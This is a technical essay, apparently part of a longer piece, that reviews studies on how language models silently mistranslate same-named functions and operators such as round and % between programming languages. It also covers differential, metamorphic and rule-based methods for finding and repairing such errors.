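In *Rectifier*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2024) studied how ChatGPT, StarCoder, CodeGen and CodeLlama translated code between C++, Java and Python. Four people sorted the 5,342 failures by cause. Depending on the model, they attributed 1.0% to 1.7% of the failures to semantic differences between the languages and 24.4% to 30.1% to differences in syntax. Across all four models, they attributed about 73 failures to semantic differences and about 1,500 to syntax.

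The semantic category covers operators and library calls. Its main example is `/` between integers in Python and Java, but it also includes a mistranslated `for` loop. Java rechecks the loop's condition before every pass, whereas Python's `range` fixes the sequence of numbers in advance. Fewer than 73 errors in this category therefore involve same-named functions and operators.

### Errors that the shares leave out

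Both studies examined only translations that failed, so a silent error that no test revealed counted as a success. Both also took programs from CodeNet, which came with just one test per program.

Pan and colleagues found that models failed more often on collections with more tests per program. GPT-4 successfully translated 82.0% of the CodeNet programs but only 61.5% of those from AVATAR, which had 6,255 tests for 499 programs. The AVATAR programs may also have been harder, so the extra tests may not explain the whole gap.

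Other failures aren't the model's fault. In their May 2026 study of 6,164 translations, Rabbi and colleagues read 150 of the about 600 that had failed with GPT-4o. Some were correct programs that failed because the compile command left out a library, the time limit was too short, or a model had converted the tests incorrectly. Excluding such cases reduces the total number of failures, which raises the share due to genuine mistakes.

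Rabbi and colleagues list `round` and `%` on negative numbers among the genuine mistakes, but they don't say how often either occurred. They put `%` under differences in semantics and `round` under logical errors and unusual inputs, so even a full count by category might not have given a total for same-named operations.

A sample of 150 is also small for measuring a rare cause. If 1% of all failures came from same-named operations, such a sample would contain 1.5 of them on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none.

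Larger studies don't necessarily count these errors separately. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 67,071 translations and classified failures as compiler errors, crashes, timeouts or wrong output. A wrong tie rule and a wrong loop boundary would both count as wrong output. The number of failures also depends heavily on the test software. A better method of extracting code from the models' answers changed the measured accuracy by roughly 53% on average, relative to its earlier level.

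*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) attributes 49.37% of failures to "static semantic errors" and 27.46% to logical errors. About 70% of the static semantic errors are function signature violations, such as a parameter of the wrong type, which a compiler can often catch. Silent errors with same-named functions would mostly be logical errors.

The researchers gave each failure only one label, and logical errors came last in their order of priority. A Java program with both a type error and the wrong rounding function would therefore be counted only as a type error.

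The choice of test programs can completely change the share of each error type. *TransLibEval* (2025), a benchmark of code that calls third-party libraries, reports that 79.58% of errors were faulty references to those libraries, such as keeping Python's `import numpy` in a Java program. A benchmark of rounding programs would presumably produce a large share of rounding errors.

### A COBOL measurement from 2026

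In April 2026, Blain had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 586 COBOL programs into Python and checked the results with a proof tool. The tool confirmed 38 errors by finding values for which the COBOL and Python versions differ. It couldn't verify another 28 translations, which may or may not be correct.

| Origin of the programs | Programs | Confirmed errors | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated automatically for the study | 440 | 0 | 0 |
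| Written by hand for the study, plus two community programs | 52 | 8 | 4 |
| Independent collections | 94 | 30 | 24 |

The overall error rate was as low as 6.5% mainly because so many of the programs were easy, generated ones. On the 94 programs from independent collections, the rate of confirmed errors was 32%.

Few of these errors seem to involve same-named operations. Blain describes 21 as mistakes with starting values or counters, 10 as mistakes in conditions and 7 as arithmetic or type errors. The last group includes lost decimal precision, operations in the wrong order and a missing `GIVING` clause, which tells COBOL where to store a result. Blain doesn't attribute any of the seven to a same-named operation. Operations in the wrong order may be the most likely candidates, because two languages can apply the same symbols in a different order. Even if all seven involved same-named operations,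 they would make up 18% of the confirmed errors and affect 1.2% of the programs.

The experiment was likely to find few such errors, though. Blain used only programs for which the tool had already proved its own translations correct. Those proofs cover mainly arithmetic and conditions, so functions for splitting or sorting text were unlikely to appear. Blain also prompted the model to use Python's exact decimal numbers, which avoids many floating-point rounding problems.

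The tool also doesn't model rounding or the truncation that occurs when COBOL stores a number, which may be the most important silent difference between the two languages. In a separate check of 754 COBOL programs, Blain found that 167 (22.1%) could produce a number too large for its field. That is an upper limit on the risk, because the check allowed inputs that might never occur in practice.

### The rate for Fortran's rounding functions

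In an October 2026 study of translation from Fortran to Python, Dai and colleagues measured the error rate on 50 code snippets selected because they contained `ANINT` or `NINT`. `NINT` rounds ties as `ANINT` does but returns an integer. Two versions of Claude translated every snippet six times.

| Model | Average number of mistranslations | Share of the 50 snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | 93% |
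| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.5 | 69% |

The percentages are correct only if each average is for one round of 50 translations, which is the natural reading. In that case, Opus 5.5 made 207 mistakes in 300 translations over six rounds. The newer model made about a quarter fewer mistakes than the older one. Dai and colleagues say that the errors remained "even after unlimited LLM attempts", but they don't explain what feedback the models received between attempts.

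They also don't report the prompt, where the snippets came from, how much the results varied between rounds, or separate results for `ANINT` and `NINT`. A reminder about ties in the prompt might have prevented many of the errors. The sample is also small. Even if the snippets were a random selection of Fortran code with these functions, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower.

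A mistranslation such as using `np.round` doesn't always produce a wrong result. A program that rounds measurements with many decimals might run for years without having to round a tie.

A test can miss a large error. In Quantum ESPRESSO's dipole result, for example, the signs changed, but the dipole's length is about 6.9 whether its three components are −4 or 4, so a test that compared only the length would pass.

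The mistranslation that Opus 5.5 introduced, `math.floor(x+0.5)`, can be harder to find than `np.round`. A test with 2.5 reveals the error in `np.round`, but the error in `math.floor(x+0.5)` appears only with a negative tie, such as -2.5, or a special case, such as the largest number below 0.5.

In the same study, Opus 5.5 mistranslated an operator from Fortran to Python. Both languages use `**` for powers, but Fortran returns an integer if both numbers are integers, so `2 ** (-1)` gives 0 in Fortran and 0.5 in Python. The Fortran program calculated `radix ** level` and then converted the result to a floating-point number. Opus 5.5 translated this as `float(radix ** level)`, which is wrong for most negative values of `level`. Dai and colleagues report this as a single case and don't give a rate.

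The 69% figure may not apply to other pairs of functions. Fortran has much less public code than Java or Python, so models have had fewer chances to learn how it rounds. No one seems to have published a rate for a more common pair, such as Python's `round` and Java's `Math.round`.

### How a high error rate can produce few failures

Dai and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 translate the parts of 15 scientific programs that their benchmarks used. After each attempt, the model received a report of any crashes and any numbers that differed from the Fortran results, and it could revise its code any number of times. The 17 benchmarks compared about 324 million output values in total.

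On 13 benchmarks, every value matched exactly. On two more, a total of seven calls to translated routines failed. The researchers traced several of these failures to tiny differences in mathematical functions and couldn't explain one, but they didn't link any to `ANINT`. The other two benchmarks gave no reliable comparison because the original Fortran programs read uninitialized memory.

The same model mistranslated most of the rounding snippets but had no known rounding failures in these larger programs, probably in part because the reports let it correct any rounding error that changed a result. Errors that affect only ties may also have remained in the code undetected because the benchmarks didn't include inputs that would expose them.

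A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the two measures fit together. Suppose a model translates 10,000 programs:

1. One program in 100 uses a rounding function, which makes 100 programs.
2. The model mistranslates the function in 69 of them.
3. The tests include a diverging input for one in five of these 69, so about 14 fail.
4. Another 1,000 programs fail for other reasons.

Rounding then accounts for 14 of 1,014 failures, or 1.4%, even though the model gets the function wrong 69% of the time. The other 55 programs with the wrong function pass their tests, so a study like those of Pan or Yin would count them as correct.

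In general, let u be the fraction of programs that use the function, e the targeted rate, d the chance that the tests reveal a mistake, and f the fraction of programs that fail for other reasons. If no program fails for both reasons, then:

share of failures = (u × e × d) / (u × e × d + f)

In the example, u is 0.01, e is 0.69, d is 0.2 and f is 0.1. The formula also shows what happens when models improve at everything except rounding:

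| Failures from other causes | Failures from rounding | Rounding's share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 14 | 12% |
| 10 | 14 | 58% |

The model makes rounding errors at the same rate in all three rows. The low shares from 2023 and 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to current models, which make far fewer mistakes with syntax and imports. Better tests would also raise the share. If every test suite in the original example included a diverging input, 69 programs would fail because of rounding, and rounding's share would be 6.5%.

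The targeted rate estimates the chance that a given translation of `ANINT` is wrong, so it is more useful for reviewing a translated program that contains the function. The share of failures is more useful for finding out which kinds of mistakes cause the most failed tests.

### Code written from descriptions

No published study seems to give a targeted rate for code that models write from descriptions. The closest evidence comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, who gave GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 2,268 programming exercises in Python and Java. They looked for confusions between the languages in four steps:

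1. From the documentation, they listed functions and operators that have the same name in Python and Java but differ in behavior, return type or the inputs they accept.
2. They picked out exercises that a model had solved correctly in one language but not in the other.
3. In those solutions, they found the lines that used something from the list.
4. If the model had used the function or operator in the same way in both languages, they took this as a sign that it had missed the difference.

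In one exercise, the model had to count the sentences that begin with "I". Its Python code passed a regular expression to `split`, which works in Java. Python's `split` searched for the pattern as literal text, didn't find it, and returned the entire passage as one sentence. For "The sky is blue. The sun is shining. I love this weather", the program would return 0 instead of 1. The model applied Java's meaning in Python, so these errors don't always come from Python habits.

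Chen and colleagues attribute 5.71% of the mistakes to incorrect knowledge from training, compared with 56.19% to misleading task descriptions and 21.26% to poor examples in the prompt. The 5.71% includes other misunderstandings of libraries and operators besides confusion between same-named functions. It is also a share of failures, so it has the same weakness as the shares for translation. The exercises averaged only three to seven tests each, so some silent errors probably passed.

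To measure how often models make these errors, researchers would have to count every use of the listed functions, including the correct ones, and test each with inputs for which the languages give different results. The task descriptions would also have to state the intended rule. The `rounded_avg` exercise, for example, did not specify how to round ties.

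## Finding the errors by running the code

The chance that a test finds a silent error depends on how common the diverging inputs are. Suppose a fraction p of all inputs diverge and a tester picks n inputs independently at random. Each one misses the error with probability 1 − p, so the chance that they all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example of a 5% sales tax, Python's and Java's rounding rules disagree for one price in 40. A test with 20 random prices therefore has a (39/40)²⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing the error. The tester needs 119 prices to reduce that chance to 5%. If a small fraction p of inputs exposes an error, the number of random inputs needed for the same 5% chance is roughly 3/p.

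The value of p depends on where the numbers come from. The average of two random integers is a tie half the time, and Python and Java disagree on half of all ties, so one pair in four exposes the difference. Random real numbers almost never expose it, because between 512 and 1,024 the 64-bit format has about 8.8 trillion numbers between consecutive integers, and only one of them is a tie.

| Random inputs to Python's and Java's rounding | Share that diverge | Chance that 20 tests all miss | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding the error |
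|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of two integers | 1 in 4 | 0.3% | 11 |
| 5% tax on prices in cents | 1 in 40 | 60% | 119 |
| Prices with cents, rounded to whole dollars | 1 in 200 | 90% | 598 |
| Floating-point numbers from 512 to 1,024 | 1 in 18 trillion | almost 100% | about 53 trillion |

At a million tests per second, the last row would take about 20 months.

CodeAbbey, a site with programming exercises, had this problem with an exercise in which ties should round up. In a forum thread, the maintainer of the automatic checker agreed that ties had probably been rare in its random tests, and changed the checker to produce more of them. A user then submitted a solution based on `round()` five times, and it passed once.

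If a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. There are 100,000 prices from $0.00 to $999.99, and a computer can round all of them in about a second. Even a function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a fast program can test in minutes.

### Benchmark tests that carry Python's rules

Many tests for code models were first written in Python. HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises from 2021, is probably the best known. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) describes how later benchmarks, such as MultiPL-E, were built by translating HumanEval's exercises and tests into other languages. If an expected result depends on a Python rule and is copied into the translated test, code in the other language has to follow that rule to pass.

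This happened with `rounded_avg`, which is HumanEval's task 103. The Python version, which appears in *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (2023), calls for rounding "to the nearest integer", and its reference solution uses Python's `round`. Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets* contains MultiPL-E's C++ version. At least three of its tests are ties:

| Inputs | Average | Expected result | C++ `round` | Dropping the fraction |
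|---|---|---|---|---|
| 964 and 977 | 970.5 | 970 | 971 | 970 |
| 996 and 997 | 996.5 | 996 | 997 | 996 |
| 560 and 851 | 705.5 | 706 | 706 | 705 |

Of the usual rules, only ties to even passes all three. A C++ program that uses C++'s own `round` fails two of them.

These expected results are correct for a translation of the Python program, but they are hard to defend if the task is to write C++ from the description. One example in the Python description has an average of 26.5 and a result of 26, which is a clue to the rounding rule, but always rounding ties down would also fit that example.

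The two Rust answers in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* use different rounding rules again. They come from RewardBench, which pairs a supposedly better answer with a worse one. The benchmark's better answer, `(m + n) / 2`, turns 705.5 into 705 and would fail the C++ test. The audit's preferred answer, `(m + n + 1) / 2`, turns 26.5 into 27 and contradicts the Python example.

Task 99, `closest_integer`, avoids the problem by stating its rule. The function takes a number as text and returns the nearest integer, and the prompt in Artificial Analysis' *HumanEval Question 99* specifies that ties go away from zero. The copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes two tests with ties:

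| Rounding rule | Result for "14.5" | Result for "-15.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by the tests | 15 | −16 |
| Ties to even (Python) | 14 | −16 |
| Ties toward positive infinity (Java) | 15 | −15 |
| Ties away from zero (C) | 15 | −16 |

Either test alone would miss one of the two wrong rounding rules, but together they catch both. The prompt's example, −14.5, would catch both by itself, because Python and Java each round it to −14 and the correct result is −15. The same tests are fair in any language.

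A reference solution can also be wrong because of how Python's `%` handles negative numbers. Task 97 asks for the product of the last digits of two integers, and the solution on Hugging Face is `abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)`. In Python, `-13 % 10` is 7, so the solution uses 7 as the last digit of −13. The same formula in Java correctly uses 3. The prompt includes an example with −15, but both languages get 5 for that number. If someone generated extra tests by running the Python solution on numbers like −13, correct Java programs would fail them.

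### Errors in converting the tests

Converting the test code can also introduce mistakes. In their 2026 study of translations, Rabbi and colleagues used models to convert tests from PyTest, a testing tool for Python, to JUnit, a similar tool for Java. The tests came from EvalPlus, which adds many more inputs to HumanEval's exercises. The conversion introduced errors in about 5% to 10% of the 164 exercises. Some converted tests contained expected results that the models had invented, so correct Java programs failed.

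Most of these errors came from mismatched types. When the prompt named the Java types, the error rate fell below 1% for all three models. Rabbi and colleagues add that asking the model to try again after a failed test can help. That seems risky, because the model might change a correct test to match a wrong program.

Rabbi, Ding and Yang had already converted the same tests to Java, C++ and JavaScript for *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), rewriting the reference solutions by hand. Their Java version averages about 748 tests per exercise, compared with 6.5 in HumanEval-X, an earlier multilingual version. They removed tests that the rewritten solutions couldn't handle, including some with integers too large for the target language. This makes the benchmark fairer but loses inputs that would reveal an overflow, so hundreds of tests may still miss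 a translation that replaces Python's unlimited integers with Java's `int`.

Multi-LCB avoids converting test code by having every program read and print plain text. A check that `binomial_coeff(5, 2)` returns 10 becomes the input "5 2" and the output "10" in all 12 of its languages. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 exercises and found none in which differences between languages made the expected results inconsistent. The exercises come from programming contests that accept many languages, so the people who write them take care to avoid such differences. A code model can still make errors on these exercises, for example by writing a Java program that uses `%` on a negative number where the solution needs Python's rule.

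### Choosing inputs that diverge

A tester who knows where two functions differ doesn't have to rely on chance. Suppose a Python function builds a label from a product code without its hyphens, the average of two scores, and a day of the week from 0 to 6:

```python
def label(code, a, b, days):
    clean = code.replace("-", "")
    average = round((a + b) / 2)
    return f"{clean} {average} {days % 7}"
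```

A code model keeps the familiar names in JavaScript:

```javascript
function label(code, a, b, days) {
  const clean = code.replace("-", "");
  const average = Math.round((a + b) / 2);
  return `${clean} ${average} ${days % 7}`;
}
```

The translation contains three silent errors. Three well-chosen inputs are enough to find them:

| Input | Python | JavaScript | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
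| "AB-1", 2, 4, 9 | AB1 3 2 | AB1 3 2 | nothing |
| "AB-1", 1, 2, 9 | AB1 2 2 | AB1 2 2 | nothing |
| "AB-1", 2, 3, 9 | AB1 2 2 | AB1 3 2 | rounding |
| "AB-1", 2, 4, −2 | AB1 3 5 | AB1 3 -2 | remainder |
| "A-B-1", 2, 4, 9 | AB1 3 2 | AB-1 3 2 | replacement |

The languages agree on the tie in the second row, so it is uninformative, as −7 days would be because it leaves no remainder. Each of the last three inputs changes one part of the first, so a difference in the results points to its cause. Combining all three changes in one input would make the errors harder to tell apart in a program that returns a single number.

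2.5 and −2.5 are useful inputs for testing rounding because each of the three common tie rules gives a different pair of results. A third input, 0.49999999999999994, catches most versions of `floor(x + 0.5)`.

In a larger program, the tester has to work backward from the call to `round` to find program inputs that trigger the difference. For example, the rounded average of a and b differs when a + b leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, as 2 + 3 does. If the calculation is too long for this, the tester can run the source program on many inputs, record the values that reach `round`, and keep the inputs whose recorded values round differently.

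Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run, is a poor guide to whether the test inputs are good enough. *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* lists three tests for `rounded_avg`, with averages of 365.5, 429 and 705.5, which Python and Java both round to 366, 429 and 706. If the prompt's example with n greater than m were added, the tests would run every line of the function. A Java translation that uses `Math.round` would pass all four tests but still be wrong for a quarter of inputs.

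### Comparing the translation with its source

In translation, nobody has to work out the expected results by hand, because the source program can supply them. This is differential testing:

1. Set up both programs to accept the same inputs.
2. Generate inputs, including ones that should diverge if the model kept a name it shouldn't have.
3. Give each program its own copy of every input. Otherwise a function that changes its input, such as JavaScript's `sort`, could affect the other program's run.
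4. Compare the results, counting a crash in only one program as a difference.
5. For each difference, find the first step at which the two programs have different values.

The comparison in step 4 is harder for numerical programs, because the outputs of two correct programs may differ slightly in the last digits. Testers usually allow a small tolerance, but a poorly chosen one can hide a real error. Suppose each program outputs 1,000 numbers, and a rounding error makes four of them differ by 1. The largest difference is 1 and the differences add up to 4, but the average difference is only 0.004, so a test that allows an average difference of 0.01 would pass. Similarly, a relative tolerance of one part in a million would hide a difference of 1 in a total of five million.

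Exact comparison has the opposite problem. If one program computes 2.5 and the other 2.4999999999999996, the difference is harmless until they round their results. Java's rounding rule then gives 3 in one program and 2 in the other, even though both apply it correctly. The tester has to look at the unrounded values to see what went wrong.

### Comparing intermediate values

A wrong value inside a program doesn't always change its final output. Suppose a shop gives customers `round(total / 2)` points on an order and free delivery if they earn at least 11. Python and Java give different points for 25 of the 100 whole-dollar totals from $0 to $99. But free delivery differs only at $21, where Python gives 10 points and Java gives 11.

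A tester who tried twenty random totals would therefore miss the error 82% of the time if they compared only the delivery decisions, and 0.3% of the time if they also compared the points.

Dai and colleagues built this kind of comparison into ForTress, their system for translating Fortran to Python. It records each procedure's inputs and outputs and the values that decide which branch the program takes. It then looks for the first procedure or branch where the two programs differ, which shows where the model should make a correction. If no test reaches a procedure, ForTress reports it as uncovered instead of counting it as a pass.

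ForTress calls the Fortran and Python versions of a procedure side by side with the same inputs. It also runs the original Fortran program with selected procedures replaced by their Python versions, which can reveal errors that appear only when procedures pass values to each other.

This works best when the translation keeps the structure of the source, since the tester has to know which values should match. It may also reveal differences that don't currently matter. If free delivery required 10 points instead of 11, both versions would make the same decision for every total, because whenever the languages disagree, Python gives an even number and Java gives the next odd one. Correcting the translation would still make sense because the shop might change the threshold later.

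### Varying the program as well as its inputs

The July 2026 study *Kaizen* combines differential testing with fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of varied inputs automatically. Its tool tests translations from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, to OpenMP, a more portable system for running code in parallel. Programmers use both with C++, so these translations involve few same-named functions with different meanings. But many of the errors are silent, and the method could work for other translations:

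1. The tool makes variants of a source program without changing what it does. It has 15 kinds of edits, such as renaming a variable, adding a loop that never runs or inserting a misleading comment.
2. It runs each variant on the developers' own test inputs to check that the results are still correct.
3. A model translates each variant.
4. If the translation compiles, the tool generates inputs for it. These include zeros, extreme values, random values, altered versions of earlier inputs, and inputs that run parts of the code not yet tested.
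5. It runs the source program and the translation on these inputs and counts the translation as correct only if they agree on all of them, within a tolerance.

This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. Here the input is a program and the edits shouldn't affect the result, so a model that can translate the original should also be able to translate a copy with renamed variables. The variants also make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published translation.

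The researchers applied this to 16 scientific programs and tested 1,583 variants, which took about 3,958 processor-hours. The three models were small, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them for this kind of translation. The table shows some results for two of the models.

| Program | Model it is based on | Translations that compiled | Translations that were correct |
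|---|---|---|---|
| `cross` (vector products) | CodeLlama 13B | 100% | 100% |
| `aidw` (map interpolation) | HPC-Coder 6.7B | 99% | 100% |
| `aidw` (map interpolation) | CodeLlama 13B | 99% | 47% |
| `winograd` (image processing) | CodeLlama 13B | 94% | 0% |
| `lif` (simulated neurons) | CodeLlama 13B | 100% | 0% |

(The researchers averaged the first percentage over five sets of variants and calculated the second from one set, so it can be slightly higher.)

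One faulty translation of `lif` was missing a line that counts down the time before a neuron can fire again. The tool had inserted two unused variables just above that line, and the model removed the line along with them. The translation still passed the developers' three test inputs, the smallest of which simulates 10,000 neurons for ten steps. It failed on a smaller generated input, with 1,280 neurons and a single step.

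In another program, a translated loop filled only the first 128 of a table's 768 columns. A test on a table with 128 columns or fewer would have passed.

For three programs, including `lif`, the tool also found inputs on which the developers' original failed and the translation passed. Differential testing shows that two programs disagree, but not which one is wrong. Some of the failures that *Kaizen* attributes to translations of `lif` may therefore come from bugs in the original.

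To find rounding errors, the tool would need to test ties, because zeros and extreme values aren't ties and random decimals almost never are. The 15 edits wouldn't help if the model wrote `Math.round` in every variant. They could help if the model made the mistake only sometimes, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with Fortran's `ANINT`, because the translations would then disagree on the right inputs. Even a much larger set of tests would leave some inputs untried, so some researchers also use checks that need no test inputs.

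### When there is no source program

When a code model writes a program from a description, there is no existing program to compare its output with. Someone has to decide what results the tests should expect, and any mistake in that decision becomes part of the tests. If the model also writes the tests, they may contain the same assumption as the program. For example, a Java program that uses `Math.round` will pass a test that expects 2.5 to round to 3, even if the customer wanted 2.

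One way around this is to have the model write the program in two languages and compare the results. For `rounded_avg`, a Python version with `round` and a Java version with `Math.round` would soon give different results. That would show that the description leaves something unspecified, but not which result is right. If both programs contained the same mistake, the comparison would not reveal it.

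Metamorphic tests can do a little more, because they check how results relate to each other without needing to know the results themselves. Two such relations separate the common rounding rules:

| Relation | Ties to even | Ties toward positive infinity | Ties away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding −x gives minus the result for x | always true | false for every tie | always true |
| Rounding x + 1 gives one more than the result for x | false for every tie | always true | false for −0.5 |

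Suppose a shop requires every refund to cancel the original charge exactly. Java's `Math.round` rounds a charge of 2.5 to 3 and the refund of −2.5 to −2, so the customer loses 1. The first relation therefore rules out `Math.round`, even if nobody has specified what 2.5 should round to. The other two rules both satisfy the relation because they treat charges and refunds alike, so the programmer has to ask the shop which one to use.

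## Finding and correcting the errors by comparing meanings

Someone who knows that JavaScript's `replace` changes only the first match can spot its misuse by reading the two programs, without running a test. Researchers have automated this kind of comparison using language models, rules that pair code in one language with code in another, and mathematical proofs.

### Comparing matching fragments

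*A test-free semantic mistakes localization framework in Neural Code Translation* presents EISP, a tool from 2024 that looks for errors in translations from Python to JavaScript. It needs only the two programs and doesn't run either of them, so it also works on fragments that have no tests or lack the imports they need to run:

1. A model matches the lines of the two programs. About 95% of these matchings were correct.
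2. EISP splits the Python program into small pieces, such as a loop, an assignment or a function call, and finds the JavaScript that matches each piece.
3. The model lists the functions and operators in both pieces.
4. The model describes how they differ. EISP then supplies descriptions from the official JavaScript documentation, and the model corrects its answer.
5. The model names the suspicious lines, if it finds any.

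In the translation that kept `s.replace('-', '')`, the two pieces look the same, and the fourth step should bring out the difference.

The researchers tried EISP on 560 faulty translations containing 786 errors. Using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, EISP flagged 82.3% of the errors. The same model found 62.0% when the researchers just asked it to think step by step. TransMap, an earlier tool that runs both programs on test inputs and compares their values, found 74.9%, but only when a person fixed each error before the tool looked for the next one. Without those fixes, TransMap found 51.3%.

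Removing the documentation lowered EISP's score by only 3.9 percentage points, while replacing the last three steps with an ordinary prompt lowered it by 18.1. GPT-4o mini had apparently learned most of the functions in training, and EISP helped mainly by making it compare them. The documentation might matter more for a language with less public code than JavaScript.

All 560 translations contained an error, so the experiment didn't measure how often EISP raises a false alarm on a correct program. EISP flagged four lines per program on average, or about 23% of the code. Picking that many lines at random would find roughly 23% of the errors.

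EISP also depends on correct descriptions, which are easy to get wrong. JavaScript's remainder takes the sign of the number being divided, but the paper's explanation of the `%` error says it takes the sign of the divisor. The divisor in the example is the length of a string, which is never negative, so under the paper's rule JavaScript would give the same result as Python and there would be no error. The paper's proposed correction, `(n % s.length + s.length) % s.length`, is still right.

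### Asking a model whether two programs agree

A simpler method is to show a model both programs and ask whether they always give the same output. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on PolyHuman, a dataset of C++, Java and Python programs that people submitted to programming contests. Each prompt contained two programs and the problem they were meant to solve, and the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers counted two programs as equivalent if both had passed all the contest's tests, and as different if only one had.

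The table shows how often four of the nine models were right about pairs in different languages. The last column gives the range over six combinations of languages.

| Model | Equivalent, C++ and Java | Equivalent, Java and Python | Equivalent, Python and C++ | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85% | 82% | 81% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63% | 62% | 64% | 86–92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 62% | 55% | 53% | 55–63% |
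| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1–2% |

Mistral 7B output "yes" for almost every pair, so its perfect scores are uninformative. The best of the nine models was o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

Even with o4-mini's accuracy, most warnings would be false, because most translations are correct. Suppose a company translates 1,000 programs from Python to Java and 50 are wrong. At its rates for these two languages, o4-mini would flag 45 of the 50 but also 171 of the 950 correct translations, so only about one in five of its warnings would be justified.

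Silent errors are probably harder to spot than the errors in PolyHuman. A Java program that uses `Math.round` where the Python original has `round` looks almost identical, and o4-mini wrongly accepted more pairs when the two programs had similar code. It also did worse on harder problems. When both programs were in the same language, it accepted 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs for the easiest problems and 33.3% for the hardest.

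Its answers also varied between runs. Sun and colleagues asked it about each of 900 pairs three times, and the answer changed for 162 of them (18%).

They then examined 81 pairs that o4-mini had got wrong at least twice. It corrected nine of these when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In another 17, the researchers' labels were wrong or the contest problem allowed several right answers. Of the 55 real mistakes that remained, the researchers attributed 11 to a misunderstood language construct or built-in function and 21 to details of execution, such as how a variable changes inside a loop.

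One of the 11 involved `binarySearch`, which finds the position of a value in a sorted list. The two programs were supposed to decide whether an array can be sorted with at most one swap. If a value occurs several times, `binarySearch` may return any of its positions, but o4-mini's reasoning relied on a particular one. When searching for 2 in the list 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, Java's `Arrays.binarySearch` returns position 2 (counting from 0), while Python's nearest equivalent, `bisect_left`, returns position 1. (C++'s `binary_search` returns only true or false.) The Java and Python functions agree whenever the value occurs exactly once, so a test without duplicates would not reveal the difference.

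Newer models did better on some of the 81 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash got the same 19 right, Opus alone got another 17, and Gemini alone got another 12. All three models' answers differed from the label on 24, though some of those labels may have been wrong.

PolyHuman's labels are a particular problem for measuring silent errors. If a Java and a Python program differ only in how they handle ties, and the contest's tests contain no ties, both programs pass and the dataset counts them as equivalent. A model that noticed the difference would be marked wrong. This problem occurs in practice, since in four of the 17 disputed cases o4-mini had identified a real difference between the programs.

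It would be more useful to ask for an input on which the two programs differ than to accept a bare "no", because anyone can check an input such as 2.5 by running both programs on it.

### Rules taken from correct translations

Jin and colleagues went a step further in 2025 with RulER, which repairs errors as well as finding them. It relies on translation rules, each of which pairs a piece of code in one language with code that does the same job in another. Writing thousands of these by hand would be slow, so RulER extracts them from a model's correct translations:

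1. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B translates a program, for example from Python to C++.
2. RulER removes the last statement of the Python program, and the model translates the shorter version.
3. If both translations pass their tests, RulER compares them. Whatever appears only in the longer one should be the translation of the removed statement.
4. RulER saves the pair as a rule and moves on to the next statement from the end.

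In one case, removing `p.sort(reverse=True)` from the Python program made `std::sort(p.rbegin(), p.rend());` disappear from the C++ version. RulER also splits rules into smaller ones and recombines them, so it can handle `t = N + len(P)` even if it has not processed that exact line before. It collected 30,182 rules for translating from Java and Python to C++ and back.

To debug a translation, RulER needs the source program, the faulty translation and a test input on which their outputs differ. It uses the rules to match up the statements, then runs both programs and looks for the first point where they take different paths or give the same variable different values. A rule then supplies the structure of a replacement. RulER repeats this until the translation passes its tests or there are no repairs left to try.

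In TransCoder's `substr` error, the Java program sets `t` to "1" on its first pass through the loop for the input "1111", while the C++ program sets it to "11". RulER flags the line that sets `t`. One of its rules pairs Java's `substring(a, b + a)` with C++'s `substr(a, b)`, so it changes `N.substr(i, l1 + i)` to `N.substr(i, l1)`. If the only test input were "1212", both programs would return 1, and there would be no failed test to give RulER.

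Jin and colleagues tested RulER on 553 faulty translations into C++. It found the error in 77.6% of them and repaired 48%. For comparison, they showed the suspicious lines to the model that the rules came from and asked it ten times for a repair.

| Origin of the faulty translations | Number | Repaired with rules | Repaired by prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | 155 | 86 | 63 |
| TransCoder-ST, a later version | 227 | 113 | 98 |
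| Codex | 64 | 39 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 107 | 29 | 1 |

As the last row shows, Qwen could repair only one of its own 107 faulty translations, but rules extracted from its correct translations repaired 29. Qwen had evidently written the right kind of code elsewhere but failed to apply it to the faulty lines.

The reliability of the rules depends on the tests behind them. Jin and colleagues checked a sample of 400 rules by hand and judged 96.5% correct. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 1,000 wrong rules. One of their example rules looks wrong. It matches a Python line that fills a table with ones to the C++ line `int S[m][m] = {1};`, which sets only the first entry to 1 and the others to 0. In their example, RulER applies this rule to a table of zeros, where it happens to work. For a table of ones, the same repair would introduce a silent error.

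A rule like that can pass its tests if the program overwrites the table before reading it. RulER could likewise learn that Python's `round(x)` corresponds to C++'s `round(x)`, since a translation with that line passes every test that doesn't contain a tie the two functions round differently.

### Proofs that leave out rounding

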